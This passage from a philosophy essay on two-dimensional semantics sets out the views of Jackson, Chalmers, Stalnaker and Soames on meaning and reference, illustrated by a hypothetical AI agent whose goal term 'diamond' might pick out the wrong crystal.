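Jackson also doubts that ordinary speakers had a settled view of what counts as "water" before Putnam. They might equally well have said that H2O comes in a water form and a non-water form, just as carbon comes as diamond and as other things. He suspects that Putnam's answer changed how philosophers use "water". The comparison with diamond is a problem for treating all kind terms alike. If an agent learnt from Putnam's discussion of "water" that only the substance matters, and applied this to "diamond" with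 carbon as the substance, it would count graphite as diamond and bring it back.

Many people use words while knowing little about what they apply to. Putnam said he could not tell beeches from elms. Jackson replies that Putnam did know one difference: the experts in his community call only beeches "beeches". Someone who has merely overheard the word "quark" uses it for whatever property it stands for among the people he got it from. They may have borrowed it too, through a chain of speakers that goes back to physicists. If the chain instead goes back to people talking about the German cheese, he was never referring to the quarks of physics.

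### How the A-intension differs from the primary intension

Jackson says A-intensions are like Chalmers' primary intensions, and the two give the same values for v1 and v2. But Jackson and Chalmers want them for different purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Jackson's project empiricist because he is looking for what causes people to classify things and coordinate as they do. It calls Chalmers' project rationalist because he is looking for links between meaning, possibility and ideal reasoning.

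Jackson needs speakers to agree because he uses a shared convention to explain how they inform each other. Chalmers does not need this agreement, since he assigns a primary intension to each thinker's token. The difference is limited, because Jackson accepts that the role can be vague and can vary between speakers and over time. A physicist and a layman even have different representational properties for "quark". But if speakers usually differed in this way and did not borrow reference from one another, the convention could not explain how they inform each other.

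The two accounts also differ in what evidence bears on them. Jackson discounts slips and distractions, but otherwise he is describing the state that actually produces a speaker's verdicts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to an internal template. Suppose an agent classifies unfamiliar crystals by dozens of unconnected rules of thumb. Ideal reflection might still lead it to one answer in each scenario, and its word would then have a primary intension. But no template would produce its verdicts, so Jackson's explanation would be false of this agent. Because his claim is a causal hypothesis, evidence about how people classify things can refute it, but that evidence has no bearing on Chalmers' Core Thesis.

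A goal term can therefore be associated with two different roles. Suppose everyone at the mine uses "diamond" for the clear, hard crystal found here. The agent, which inspects samples under an ultraviolet lamp, has come to use it for the crystal found here that glows blue. In v1, the same crystal, C, fits both descriptions. In another world, v5, the clear, hard crystal is Z, which does not glow, and the crystal that glows blue is Y, which is soft and cloudy. If v5 turns out to be actual, the speakers' shared role picks out Z, while the role associated with the agent's own token picks out Y.

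On Chalmers' account, an agent that then collected Y would be reasoning correctly with its own word, but on Jackson's account it would not have properly learnt the word that everyone else at the mine uses. The engineers presumably wanted Z, because they gave the instruction in the shared language. They could get it by having the agent treat "diamond" as a borrowed word, as a layman treats "quark", provided the engineers themselves agree on what the word is for.

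Jackson also points out that his argument covers only words in a public language. If there is a language of thought, an inner system of symbols in which thinking takes place, its words have no representational properties in his sense, because nobody knows what they are or has agreed on how to use them. He allows that they may represent things in some other way. So an English instruction to produce diamond has an A-intension, but this argument does not give one to an internal representation that the agent formed during training, even if that representation steers the agent's behaviour.

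### "Right" and mature folk morality

Goal terms such as "welfare" are evaluative, and Jackson has an account of at least one evaluative word, "right". In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that moral terms get their meanings from their places in folk morality, the body of moral opinion that ordinary people share. Folk morality includes opinions about which acts are right or wrong, such as that killing is typically wrong. It also includes connections between moral terms, such as that the best option is always permissible, and between moral beliefs and behaviour, such as that people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

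To define "right", they write all of this as one long sentence T and replace each moral term with a variable:

y is right if and only if there are properties x₁, …, xₙ such that T(x₁, …, xₙ) and y has xᵢ,

where xᵢ stands where "rightness" stood in T. Suppose, for illustration, that T said only that keeping a promise is usually right, that no act is both right and wrong, and that people tend to do what they believe is right. An act would then be right if it had a property x₁ which, together with some property x₂ in the place of wrongness, made those three clauses true. Far too many properties would pass such a short test. The real T is much longer, and moral philosophers disagree about what passes it.

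The definition contains no "actually", so by Jackson's criterion the A- and C-intensions of "right" coincide, unless a clause in T implicitly contains an equivalent device. If they coincide, "right" behaves like the description "the clear, hard crystal common here" and not like the rigid "diamond". If a different property filled the rightness place in some counterfactual situation, acts with that property would be right there. An agent with "right" as its goal term would then follow the role both when it learned what its surroundings were like and when it compared possible outcomes.

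Parts of present folk morality may be inconsistent or indefensible, as people's conflicting first reactions to variants of the trolley problem suggest. Jackson and Pettit therefore want to frame the definition in terms of mature folk morality, the theory people will end up converging on, "whatever that turns out to be, precisely". If T consists of the clauses of that theory, the two intensions still coincide. But someone could also read T as short for "the theory on which we will actually converge", which restores the missing "actually". Suppose that moral opinion matures into utilitarianism in world u1 and into a Kantian theory in u2, and take an act of punishing an innocent person to prevent a riot. With u1 as actual, the act might be right in both columns of the matrix, and with u2 as actual, wrong in both, which is the pattern of the rigid "diamond". The formula fits the reading without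 "actually" better, because it contains the theory itself, not a description of it.

The idea that folk morality matures also makes it somewhat harder to contrast Jackson with Chalmers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jackson held in the 1998 book that someone who changes their verdict on a purely hypothetical case changes the meaning of their term. Yet folk morality matures partly because people change such verdicts. Jackson could count only the verdicts people would give after reflection, but this would bring him closer to Chalmers' ideal reasoner and further from the dispositions that explain how people talk now.

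Jackson and Pettit hope that people will converge on a single mature morality, but accept that there may turn out to be several, which agree on a lot without giving "right" quite the same meaning. Some moral disagreements would then be merely verbal. Speakers couldn't avoid this by intending to mean whatever others mean. Someone who knows little about boxing can accept that a fighter lost on a TKO, in whatever sense boxing people give the term, but he doesn't thereby give it their meaning. If he did, he would have no reason to ask what a TKO is. An agent told to promote "whatever people mean by 'welfare'" would be in the same position, and the people it asked might not all mean the same thing.

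### Do speakers share one condition?

Jackson's convention requires nearly all speakers to associate the same reference-fixing condition with a word, and it must be obvious to nearly all of them that they do. Critics have challenged both requirements.

The demand for a shared condition looks too strong for names, since two people can both use "Barack Obama" competently and identify him in entirely different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites surveys in which English speakers from different ethnic or social backgrounds classified hypothetical cases differently, including versions of Twin Earth. Jackson replies that the everyday coordination he set out to explain requires significant overall similarity between speakers' conditions, not a perfect match.

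Suppose three speakers at the mine use "diamond" differently. Ann requires a crystal to be clear and hard, Ben requires it to be hard and local, and Cal requires it to be clear and local. Ordinary stones there have all three features, so the speakers never disagree at work. Then someone brings in a clear, hard stone from another region. Ann calls it diamond, and the others don't. Whenever a stone lacks exactly one of the features, one speaker accepts it and two reject it. If they decide by majority vote, they will reject every such stone and apply "diamond" only to stones with all three features, a condition that none of them associates with the word.

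The overlap is therefore enough for the coordination Jackson wants to explain, but it gives little guidance about unfamiliar cases. This matters more for a goal term than for ordinary talk. People who disagree about an odd stone can stop and discuss it, whereas an agent may have to classify millions of them before anybody notices a difference.

Frederick Kroon and Laura Schroeter press the other demand, arguing that speakers are in no position to know how much the understanding of a word varies across their community. Ann cannot tell from ordinary conversation that Ben does not care whether a stone is clear. If speakers don't know what the standard practice is, they can hardly be following a convention to conform to it. A defender of Jackson can answer that communal standards are bound to be somewhat indeterminate. This seems fair for borderline cases, but it implies that in those cases there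 is no shared role for an agent to follow.

Kroon also questions what the communication argument establishes. In *A-intensions and communication* (2004), he is willing to grant that associated properties help to fix reference, but doubts that speakers also communicate them. If Ann tells Ben that there is diamond in the north shaft, he can find it by its hardness and origin even if she had its clarity and hardness in mind. Communication succeeds as long as both conditions pick out C, and it is not obvious that Ann also had to convey her condition to Ben.

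Several critics, including Kroon and Schroeter, explain coordination differently. On their account, speakers coordinate because they belong to the same community, share a history of using the word, and are generally disposed to hold their own use accountable to the community's. Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that fluent participation in the practice can take many forms with "no single core of agreement". Jackson would object, as he does with Pettit, that intending to mean what others mean doesn't guarantee success. But these critics rely on causal and historical ties between speakers as well as on that intention.

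The seminar does not decide between the two explanations, because people who shared a practice but not a condition could also have turned up in the right room. An unusual stone that some speakers call "diamond" and others don't would be a better test. If they treat their disagreement as factual and look for evidence about the stuff they have all been calling "diamond", that supports the critics. Jackson would instead expect them to discover that they had been using the word slightly differently.

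## Stalnaker on the diagonal as a record of how meaning depends on fact

Jackson's critics hold that people can share a word without sharing a condition for applying it. If they are right, the agent and its engineers could both mean C by "diamond" simply because of how each acquired the word. The matrix for "diamond" would then need a different explanation from the ones Chalmers and Jackson give. Stalnaker gave one in "Assertion" (1978), a paper about conversation in which he tried to explain how a necessary truth can be informative.

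### Necessary truths that inform

In "Assertion", a proposition is a function from possible worlds to truth values. The context set contains the worlds compatible with everything the people in a conversation take for granted. Sider, in *Stalnaker on Assertion*, quotes Stalnaker describing these worlds as the "live options" in the conversation. To assert something is to propose removing from the context set every world in which it is false. If an engineer says that the north shaft has flooded and nobody objects, everyone stops considering worlds in which it is dry.

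A necessary truth is true in every world, so asserting one should rule out no possibilities. Stalnaker also accepts the direct reference theory, on which a name's meaning is just its bearer. "Hesperus is Phosphorus" and "Hesperus is Hesperus" then express the same proposition, although only the first is informative.

One could respond by making propositions more fine-grained, so that they include the way a person thinks of the planet. Stanley's *“Assertion” and Intentionality* explains why Stalnaker doesn't want to do this. Stalnaker wants a naturalistic account of how a physical creature can represent anything. Roughly, a creature believes that p if it is in a state that it would be in, under optimal conditions, only if p were true and because p was true, and if this state also guides what it does to satisfy its desires. The first condition treats a belief as indicating something in the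 way a tree's rings indicate its age. Stalnaker thinks that a state which indicates one proposition also indicates any other that is true in exactly the same worlds, so he keeps the coarse propositions and looks elsewhere for the new information.

### Daniels, O'Leary and the diagonal

In *Assertion Revisited*, a later paper that defends and amends the account, Stalnaker uses the example of Daniels telling O'Leary that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Before hearing this, O'Leary thought that one body might appear where Venus in fact appears in the evening, and a different body where it appears in the morning, and that people might call the first "Hesperus" and the second "Phosphorus". Let i be the actual world and j a world like the one O'Leary thought possible. Hesperus and Phosphorus are not distinct in j, because they are not distinct in any world. But the names have different bearers in j, so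 anyone there who said "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would be saying something false.

| "Hesperus is Phosphorus" | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| i | T | T |
| j | F | F |

The truth of an utterance depends on the facts in two ways, because the facts determine both which proposition it expresses and whether that proposition is true. The rows represent the first kind of dependence and the columns represent the second. Stalnaker uses the term "propositional concept" for the function from worlds to the propositions that the utterance would express in them. Daniels wants O'Leary to rule out j and keep i. The necessary truth in the first row rules out neither world, and the necessary falsehood in the second row rules out both. The diagonal is true at i and false at j, so it rules out only j, as Daniels wants.

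O'Leary still needs a reason to take Daniels to be communicating the diagonal. "Assertion" supplies one with three rules that speakers presume each other to follow:

1. What a speaker asserts is true in some worlds of the context set and false in others.
2. The utterance expresses a proposition in every world of the context set, and that proposition has a truth value in each of them.
3. The utterance expresses the same proposition in every world of the context set.

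The third rule holds because speakers presume that their hearers understand them. Someone who can't tell whether he is in i or j can't tell which proposition Daniels's words express, so Daniels seems to have broken the rule. Stalnaker borrows from Paul Grice, who argued that hearers expect speakers to cooperate and will reinterpret a remark that would otherwise be uncooperative. O'Leary therefore looks for a proposition that Daniels could reasonably be trying to convey, and finds the diagonal. This step, called diagonalization, replaces the matrix with one that reads T, F in both rows, which satisfies all three rules.

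The utterance breaks the first rule too, but Stanley points out that this alone would not make the diagonal informative. If both names referred to Venus in every world of the context set, every cell would contain T, including those on the diagonal. O'Leary can learn something only if he is partly ignorant of what the names refer to. That requirement seems right for another of Stalnaker's examples, "An ophthalmologist is an eye doctor", which people say to teach someone a word, but less natural for a discovery about the sky. Stalnaker answers that the information is about both words and planets, since what the names refer to depends on how the solar system is arranged.

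Diagonalization also works for names that may have no bearer, which could be useful for an agent whose goal term turns out to apply to nothing. Sider gives the example "Sherlock Holmes does not exist". In world i, Conan Doyle wrote fiction. In j, he wrote true reports about a detective called Sherlock Holmes. In k, he was a detective whose real name was "Sherlock Holmes", and he wrote his autobiography under the pseudonym "Conan Doyle".

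| "Sherlock Holmes does not exist" | i | j | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | T | T | T |
| j | T | F | T |
| k | F | F | F |

The name has no bearer in i and different bearers in j and k. The man it names in k exists in all three worlds, so the last row is all F. The diagonal is T, F, F, from which the hearer learns that the stories are fiction.

### When the diagonal makes no difference

Suppose an engineer tells the agent that the tray holds diamond, and the agent knows neither what the samples consist of nor what is in the tray. There are four live options:

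| "The tray holds diamond" | samples C, tray C | samples C, tray Z | samples Z, tray C | samples Z, tray Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| samples C, tray C | T | F | T | F |
| samples C, tray Z | T | F | T | F |
| samples Z, tray C | F | T | F | T |
| samples Z, tray Z | F | T | F | T |

In the first two rows, the sentence expresses the proposition that the tray holds C, and in the last two, the proposition that it holds Z. The diagonal is T, F, F, T, which is the proposition that the tray holds the same stuff as the samples. An agent that accepts this proposition can rule out the two middle worlds without finding out which crystal it has.

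Suppose that the laboratory has already found C in the samples. Only the first two worlds remain, and within them both rows are T, F, as is the diagonal. Stalnaker regards this as the normal case. When people know what their words mean, the diagonal and the ordinary content coincide relative to the context, and nobody has to reinterpret anything. The engineer is then simply telling the agent that the tray holds C. The descriptive role helped describe the possibilities that the agent couldn't tell apart, but it isn't part of the sentence's content.

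### What explains what

Chalmers and Jackson would assign the same truth values to these diagonals, but Stalnaker disagrees with them about why the diagonals have those values. He explains the disagreement by comparing his own account with Kaplan's. On Kaplan's account, when Stalnaker says "I am flying to Canberra tomorrow", the sentence's character is prior to its content and, together with who is speaking and when, explains which proposition he expresses.

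With "Hesperus is Phosphorus" the order of explanation is reversed. The utterance has the propositional concept T, T / F, F because the sentence expresses a necessary truth in the language people speak in i and a necessary falsehood in the language they speak in j. These contents explain the propositional concept, and one can then read the diagonal off it. If asked why the names have those bearers in those worlds, Stalnaker would mention causal links between the speakers and the planets, not a rule that the speakers grasp.

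Likewise, the second row for "diamond" contains Z because the engineers in v2 put their labels on Z. The word's meaning in v1 plays no part in this explanation, so the diagonal is derivative and not part of that meaning.

People can still often fill in the second row. On Stalnaker's account, as Pettit (2004) describes it in *Descriptivism, Rigidified and Anchored*, they do so by drawing on a mixture of knowledge. Some of it may come from the habits that make them competent with the word, and some is plainly empirical. Pettit adds that they might even piece together the whole function this way. But the function would not guide their use of the word, whereas on the descriptivist account it does, so it would not be one of the word's semantic values.

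Kaplan's order of explanation and Stalnaker's can both apply to the same remark. In Stalnaker's example, Pierre lives in London without realising that it is the city he has heard of as "Londres". He says in French that Londres is pretty but this city is not, and Jacques replies that this city is Londres. The character of "this city" explains which proposition Jacques's words express in each world that Pierre considers possible. Those propositions make up the propositional concept, and Pierre learns where he is from its diagonal. Stalnaker therefore accepts Kaplan's approach but objects to extending it to nearly all descriptive words. He calls this extension the generalized Kaplan interpretation and attributes it to Chalmers and Jackson, while allowing that neither might put it quite as he does.

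### Meaning is contingent on every theory

Stalnaker points out that on any theory of meaning, it is contingent that words mean what they do. Suppose Jackson is right that "diamond" means something like "the actual clear, hard crystal found here". Something about English speakers must make it mean that, and they could have used the same sound for steel. One can therefore construct a propositional concept for "diamond" whether Jackson or Stalnaker is right.

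So the fact that "diamond" has a matrix doesn't settle whether the role is part of its meaning. Even Pettit, who defends a form of descriptivism, agrees that the framework doesn't support it.

In the causal theory of names, the same historical facts can either explain why a name has its meaning or be part of that meaning. On the direct reference view, a historical chain of uses explains why a name has its bearer, and the name's meaning is just that bearer. On causal descriptivism, the name means something like "the individual at the other end of the chain that brought this name to me". Both views give the name the same bearer, but the speaker describes the chain only on the second.

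Everyone agrees that if v2 is actual, "diamond" applies to Z. The remaining, fairly narrow dispute is whether the word applies to whatever fills the role because of what it means or because of how people use it. Stalnaker cares about the order of explanation and what each order requires of a theory of thought, not about who gets to use the label "meaning".

The choice affects what anyone can know a priori. Chalmers rejected contextual intensions because any string of letters could have meant anything, and propositional concepts have the same problem. Even "7 + 5 = 12" has a contingent diagonal for someone unsure whether the writer is using base 8, in which "12" stands for ten. In "Assertion", Stalnaker suggested defining a priori truth as having a necessary diagonal. He now calls the suggestion ill-considered, since at best it yields a notion that changes with the context.

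"Diamond is the clear, hard crystal common here" has the diagonal T, T for v1 and v2, but only because the word has the same sort of history in both worlds. Suppose the laboratory finds Z and the agent refuses to call it diamond. On Chalmers' account, the agent has reasoned badly or changed what it means by "diamond". Stalnaker can also say that the agent is wrong, because its word has referred to Z all along. But on his account the mistake is an ordinary factual one about what a word refers to, and the agent may not be able to discover it by reflection.

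### The argument against internalism

Stalnaker's case for his order of explanation depends largely on his externalism about thought. Internalists hold that what goes on inside a thinker determines the content of their thoughts, whereas externalists hold that the content also depends on how the thinker is related to their surroundings. Stalnaker argues that the generalized Kaplan interpretation needs internalism. If a speaker would grasp the same A-intension whether v1 or v2 was actual, then neither C nor Z can give that A-intension its content.

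Chalmers describes his scenarios in semantically neutral words, and Stalnaker wants to know what facts give those words their intensions. Chalmers' definition doesn't answer this, because it takes a priori knowledge as given. The best internalist answer Stalnaker knows of is David Lewis's global descriptivism. Defining "diamond" in terms of "clear" and "hard" only raises the same question about those words, so Lewis interprets the whole vocabulary at once. He takes everything a thinker holds true, replaces all the non-logical terms with variables, and reads the result as the claim that there are things, properties and relations that fit this pattern. Jackson and Pettit treat moral terms the same way, but they can use the rest of the language to fix the pattern.

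If a thinker's whole theory were that all swans are black, the theory would then amount only to the claim that there are two properties such that everything with the first also has the second, which is hardly a claim about swans. A longer theory helps, but not enough, because Putnam showed that if every property counts, however gerrymandered, some choice of properties will make the theory true in any world with the right number of things in it. Lewis therefore allows only fairly natural properties. Stalnaker is willing to see whether this works, but he raises two further objections.

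The first concerns holism. If the content of each belief depends on the whole theory, then any change of mind alters the content of every belief, and no two people ever mean quite the same thing. Chalmers and Jackson accept much of this. They suggest that "water comes out of taps" might be a priori for someone in a city but not for someone on a beach. These two people still have the same C-intension for "water", so they are talking about the same substance. Stalnaker replies that, on this account, a hearer hardly ever comes to believe what the speaker believes.

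The objection may also count against Stalnaker. Schwarz notes in *Stalnaker on Reinterpreting Assertions* that diagonals also vary with the speaker and the context, and that Stalnaker uses them as the content of remarks like the one Daniels makes. Stalnaker can reply that he needs diagonals only in special cases and that ordinary communication has stable contents, but Schwarz doubts that the cases are special.

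Stalnaker's other objection is that internalism makes all thought indirect. Gareth Evans introduced "Julius" as a rigid name for whoever invented the zip. Most people who learn the name this way have no idea who Julius is. When they say that Julius was born in Minsk, they believe only that the inventor of the zip, whoever that was, was born there. Everyone in the debate agrees that the diagonal gives the content of their belief. But on global descriptivism all words are like "Julius", so nobody would ever know what they were talking about. Learning that water is H2O would not make anyone's thought about water more direct, because they would know hydrogen and oxygen only as whatever fits some further description.

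Pettit thinks a descriptivist can avoid both objections by requiring causal contact with the things the words describe. His example is a child whose parents teach it "blue" by pointing at blue things. The lesson works only if the child notices how the things look. Once it has the concepts, the child can work out by reflecting on its own practice that blueness is the property its parents showed it, the one that makes things look blue in normal conditions. This is a priori for everyone who shares the practice, much as Chalmers and Jackson would want. But the child was looking at blueness all along, so it is not in the position of someone wondering who Julius was. Pettit admits that a view that relies this much on causation may no longer count as descriptivism.

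The diamond agent also learned its word from samples, and is better acquainted with C than most people are with the inventor of the zip. On Pettit's account, whether the role is part of the word's meaning would depend on what the training did. If the agent came to believe that diamonds look a certain way, and uses that belief to classify crystals, it resembles the child. If the samples tuned its responses without giving it such a belief, Stalnaker's account seems to fit it better.

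### Keeping the a priori

One might accept that the matrix is metasemantic and still want some truths about diamond to be a priori. In a 2001 symposium, Stalnaker and Thomas Baldwin agreed that names are not hidden indexicals and that Kripke's examples call for a metasemantic theory. Stalnaker concluded that the framework does not support the idea of purely conceptual a priori truth, but Baldwin thought it could support that idea if one starts from stipulations and treats them as things people do with language.

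Suppose an engineer says "let 'diamond' name whatever these samples consist of". If the stipulation succeeds, she can know without examining the samples that diamond is what they consist of. Kripke's remarks about the metre bar are similar, and Baldwin claims that his own position fits Kripke's discussion. Whatever is a priori here seems to come from the stipulation, so it is available to the engineer in a way that it isn't to the agent, which learned from crystals already labelled. Chalmers would attribute such a difference to two primary intensions. On Baldwin's approach, the engineer and the agent could use the word with the same meaning and differ only in which of them introduced it.

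Gregory Bochner also wants to keep a priori knowledge, but in *The Metasyntactic Interpretation of Two-Dimensionalism* (2013) he argues that Stalnaker's matrix conflicts with a natural version of the causal theory, on which a name has its bearer essentially. If that version is right, a name for Mars that sounded like "Hesperus" would be a different name. There would then be no world in which "Hesperus" itself referred to Mars, and the row of Fs in the matrix for "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would disappear. One could identify the name by its sound instead, but Stalnaker lost a priori knowledge because a sound can mean anything.

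Bochner (2009) had already proposed a solution in *Three-Dimensional Semantics*. In his example, John knows that "Hesperus" names the evening star but not whether the evening star is Venus, Mars or Uranus. So for all John knows, he could be using any of three words, which essentially name Venus, Mars and Uranus respectively. Bochner calls the function from worlds considered as actual to words a metacharacter. John's description picks out a word, whereas the descriptions of Chalmers and Jackson pick out a planet. Whichever word it turns out to be, John can know a priori that "Hesperus is the evening star" expresses a truth. Somebody who identifies the word by another description would know something else a priori.

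On Bochner's proposal, a speaker is competent with a name only if they have a description that fits only its bearer, but Kripke's example of people who know only that Feynman was a physicist suggests that many competent speakers have no such description. Stalnaker may not need the proposal. He says that an utterance in another world need not literally be the one Daniels produced, as long as it is clear which utterance in that world corresponds to his. If the same goes for names, then O'Leary's world j can contain a different name that he would take for "Hesperus", and the row of Fs returns. Bochner might reply that this concedes his main point, since O'Leary would then be unsure which word he had heard.

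### Which worlds to include

Stalnaker introduced these corresponding utterances, which he calls epistemic counterparts, in response to Chalmers. Suppose Daniels says "Empedocles leaped" and O'Leary thinks Daniels is speaking German and has said "Empedocles liebt", meaning that Empedocles loves. A row in the matrix for the world O'Leary has in mind seems to require the same utterance to be English in one world and German in another. Counterparts avoid this problem because each world that O'Leary considers possible contains one obvious utterance to look at. But this works only for worlds in which somebody says something. Stalnaker accepts that a propositional concept is well-defined only for a limited range of worlds, which varies with the context.

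Stalnaker also applies the method to reports of what people believe. Since there may be no utterance to interpret, one has to ask what the reporter's words would have meant if somebody had uttered them in the world in question. He calls this question vague and the procedure ad hoc, and says that it needs charitable interpretation case by case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Objections to the Metasemantic Interpretation* also calls the metasemantic use of the framework ad hoc and context-sensitive. It adds that the Gricean rules may select the wrong proposition, or none at all if they require everyone in a conversation to know exactly what the others take for granted. Stalnaker is less attached to the rules than to the idea that sets of possible worlds can capture what people say and think.

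This flexibility is less of a problem for a theory of conversation than it would be for a theory of meaning. A theory of conversation only has to cover the possibilities that the participants are considering. An agent's designers, however, might want to know what its goal term will apply to under hypotheses nobody has yet considered. They can't get an answer from a propositional concept until they decide which uses of the word, in which worlds, count.

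Schwarz argues that Stalnaker can't keep diagonalization to special occasions. Suppose someone tells O'Leary that Hesperus is 12,000 km across before Daniels tells him that Hesperus is Phosphorus. Worlds in which the two names have different bearers must already be open possibilities, or Daniels could not rule them out. In some of those worlds at least one of the names doesn't refer to Venus. If it is "Hesperus", the remark about Hesperus's size expresses different propositions in different worlds, and O'Leary has to diagonalize. If it is "Phosphorus", the same goes for a remark about the size of Phosphorus. This will happen whenever a hearer doesn't know that two names have the same bearer, which is very common. Schwarz also asks why such worlds matter only in conversations with O'Leary, since hardly anyone is completely certain that the names have the same bearer. If most remarks need the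 diagonal, it is hard to see why the diagonal isn't the standard content.

Stalnaker could reply that people ignore remote doubts in most conversations, and that his context sets contain only the possibilities they treat as open. That seems a good answer to the question about certainty. It helps less with the first point, because O'Leary's ignorance is not remote.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Do Not Diagonalize*, objects to treating the diagonal as what a speaker asserts. He grants that hearers often reason in the way Stalnaker describes. For example, someone who gets John Perry's imagined unsigned postcard, which reads "I am having a good time", can gather that whoever wrote it was having a good time, but not who wrote it. But Kirk-Giannini argues that diagonals conflict with people's judgements about when an assertion would be true or false. He proposes that the content of an assertion is what the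 speaker becomes committed to, which may differ from what the hearer can learn from it. An engineer who says that the tray holds diamond could then be committed to its holding C, even if the agent can gather only that the tray matches the samples.

The coarse propositions that gave Stalnaker his original problem also cause trouble for goals. Stanley quotes an example from Hartry Field. Someone who knows little mathematics will behave differently if Field offers $1,000 for a flat map that needs more than four colours than if he offers it for trisecting a 60-degree angle with straightedge and compass. Both tasks are impossible, so on Stalnaker's account the desires to do them have the same content. Stalnaker could say that the two desires concern different diagonals, since the words that describe the tasks could have meant different things. Stanley objects that this kind of reply needs independent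 support. Stalnaker reinterpreted such examples because he thought the coarse propositions were all one needs to explain what people do, and Field's example suggests that they are not.

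## Soames on names and kind terms without descriptive meaning

Stalnaker needs the diagonal because he takes the content of a sentence to be a set of possible worlds, which implies that no necessary truth can be informative. Scott Soames agrees that a name contributes only its bearer to that content, but he denies that the content is a set of worlds. He concludes that a theory of names and kind terms needs neither the diagonal nor the primary intension. He argues for this at length in the book *Reference and Description* (2005) and more briefly in *Ambitious Two-Dimensionalism* (Soames 2023).

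### Gödel, Schmidt and reference without a role

Soames divides Kripke's case against descriptive theories of names into three arguments. The modal argument is that names and descriptions can pick out different things in counterfactual situations. A defender of descriptions can answer this by making the description rigid, for example by adding the word "actual". The epistemological argument is that if "Gödel" meant "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic", we could know a priori that Gödel, if he existed, proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but we can't. The third argument, which Soames calls semantic, concerns the weaker claim that a description in the speaker's mind fixes what a name refers to, even if it doesn't give the name's meaning.

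The third argument relies on cases of ignorance and error. Suppose that all Ann has heard about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness theorem, and that, as in Kripke's story, Schmidt really proved it. If Ann's description fixed the reference of her word "Gödel", she would have been referring to Schmidt, and her sentence "Gödel proved the theorem" would have been true. Most philosophers judge that she was referring to Gödel and had a false belief about him. An example of ignorance is the person who knows only that Feynman was a physicist.

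Kind terms seem to allow the same sort of error. Suppose everyone at a mine would explain "diamond" as "the hardest crystal in the region", but a harder crystal lies unnoticed under the south shaft. It would be odd to say they had been talking about that crystal.

Jackson answered that people can make such judgements only because an implicit condition guides them. Soames (2006), in *The Substance and Significance of the Dispute over Two-Dimensionalism*, replies that Jackson's argument requires speakers to have a much stronger ability than his critics' argument does. To refute a proposed description, a critic needs only one scenario in which the description and the name pick out different things. To extract a reference-fixing condition, Jackson needs speakers who can say what the name refers to in every scenario. The condition also can't be circular. A speaker might identify Tegucigalpa as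 the capital of Honduras, and Honduras as the country containing Tegucigalpa. She can find either place in a scenario that mentions the other by name, but her two descriptions together don't fix the reference of either word.

Soames also doubts that the judgements reveal meanings. We can easily imagine people who use "and" to mean what we mean by "or", and we could recognise from their behaviour that they do. Even if some description captures what we go by when we recognise this, it wouldn't be part of the meaning of "and", which is just conjunction. The description would record metasemantic facts, which Soames calls foundational or pre-semantic. He thinks the facts about how people introduce names and pass them on are of this sort.

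This also affects causal descriptivism, which makes a name's history part of its meaning. Soames grants that speakers probably associate a name with a description like "whatever the earlier uses that mine derives from refer to". That description always picks out the right thing, but only because the speaker's use has already inherited a referent, so the description can't be what gives the use its referent.

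On this view, a speaker needs very little to be competent with a name. She must either intend to use the name for what it already refers to in her community, or be acquainted with something and name it herself. She must also realise that to say "n is F" is to say of that thing that it is F. For some names she may also need to know a general fact, such as that the bearer is a human being. Similarly, Soames says that an otherwise competent English speaker can use "water" if she knows that it stands for some natural kind, even if she can only describe the kind as the one that "water" stands for. Jackson replied that this was the sort of account he liked, because Soames had supplied a description of his own. Soames answered that a speaker who accepts "There is water nearby" may well believe something about the word "water", but the sentence itself is not about words.

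This gives Soames an answer to the argument from communication. Jackson had pointed out that a sentence such as "The conference is in London" helps people get to the conference. For Soames, they need only know that "London" refers to London and recognise the word in other sentences, such as an airline's list of destinations. An agent could likewise match "There is diamond in the north shaft" with other sentences about diamond that it has stored. That explains how the agent uses what it hears, but it must eventually pick up a crystal, and for this it needs some way of telling which crystals are diamond. Soames can allow that it has one, but he denies that having a particular one is part of understanding the word.

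### Strong and weak two-dimensionalism

Soames has no quarrel with Kaplan's theory of "I", which he calls benign two-dimensionalism. His target is "ambitious" two-dimensionalism, which uses two dimensions to explain every necessary a posteriori truth and every contingent a priori one. He counts Stalnaker's paper "Assertion" as a pragmatic version. The semantic versions share these claims:

- Every sentence has a primary and a secondary intension, which come from a Kaplan-style character.
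- Descriptions fix the reference of every name and kind term, and each such term is synonymous with a rigid form of its description.
- "Necessarily" operates on the secondary intension of the sentence that follows it.

Strong and weak two-dimensionalism differ over "knows", "believes" and "it is a priori that". On the strong version, which Soames finds suggested in Jackson's 1998 book and in Chalmers' *The Conscious Mind* (1996), these expressions operate on the primary intension. Someone who knows that diamond is a carbon lattice knows that the clear, hard crystal common here is a carbon lattice. That proposition is contingent, so it is not surprising that establishing it takes laboratory work. A strong two-dimensionalist therefore says that no proposition is both necessary and knowable only a posteriori, and that apparent examples come from confusing two propositions, one necessary and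 the other knowable only a posteriori.

On weak two-dimensionalism, the person knows the secondary intension, which is the necessary truth itself. She knows it by accepting a sentence whose character yields that truth in her context, and her knowledge is a posteriori because she needs evidence that her context is one in which the sentence is true. Soames also finds a hybrid view in a 2002 paper by Chalmers, on which reports of knowledge and belief depend on both intensions.

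### The argument from "necessarily" and "knows"

Let |S|(v, w) be the truth value of sentence S at world w considered as counterfactual, when v is considered as actual. For simplicity, Soames ignores speakers and times here and treats a context as just a possible world. Then:

- The primary intension of S assigns |S|(w, w) to each world w.
- The secondary intension of S, with v as actual, assigns |S|(v, w) to each world w.
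- "Necessarily S" is true at (v, w) if and only if |S|(v, u) is true for every world u.
- On strong two-dimensionalism, "Ann knows that S" is true at (v, w) if and only if Ann, in w, knows the primary intension of S.

The last two clauses conflict when a sentence contains both operators. Suppose that v1 is actual, that C burns if it gets hot enough, and that Z is fireproof. Suppose too that v2, where Z is the common crystal, contains a little C. The following sentence puts Soames' argument into the diamond case:

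*Necessarily, if Ann knows that diamond is fireproof, then diamond is fireproof.*

1. On strong two-dimensionalism, "Diamond is fireproof" has the same primary intension as "The clear, hard crystal common here is fireproof".
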